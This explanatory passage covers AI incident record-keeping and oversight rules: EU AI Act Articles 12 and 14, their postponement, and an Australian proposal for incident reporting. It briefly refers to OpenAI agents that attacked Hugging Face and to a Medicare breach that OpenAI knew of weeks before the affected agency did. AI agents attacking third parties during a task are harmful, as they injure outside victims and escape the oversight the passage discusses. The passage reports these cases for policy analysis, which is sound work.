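In August 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommended that developers and the companies using their agents keep activity logs and information about tools, and give them to investigators on request. It treats these records as a way to find the causes of an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping, but only for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit.

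The Act sets separate duties for records and oversight. Article 12 requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The provider and the organisation using the system must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Article 14 requires that these systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override its output and stop it. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which resembles the approval fatigue seen among users of coding agents. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

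These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

An assistant that pays supplier invoices would not normally count as high-risk, and neither would most coding agents. The Act also exempts much of the research and testing developers do before releasing a system. The Act therefore probably would not have required OpenAI to log the agents that attacked Hugging Face or to have anyone watch them.

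The articles on logging and oversight also set no deadline for telling an outside victim. Australia's government is considering requiring companies to report security incidents involving AI, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome such a rule. OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach 29 days before Services Australia did, and a short deadline could have removed most of that delay.
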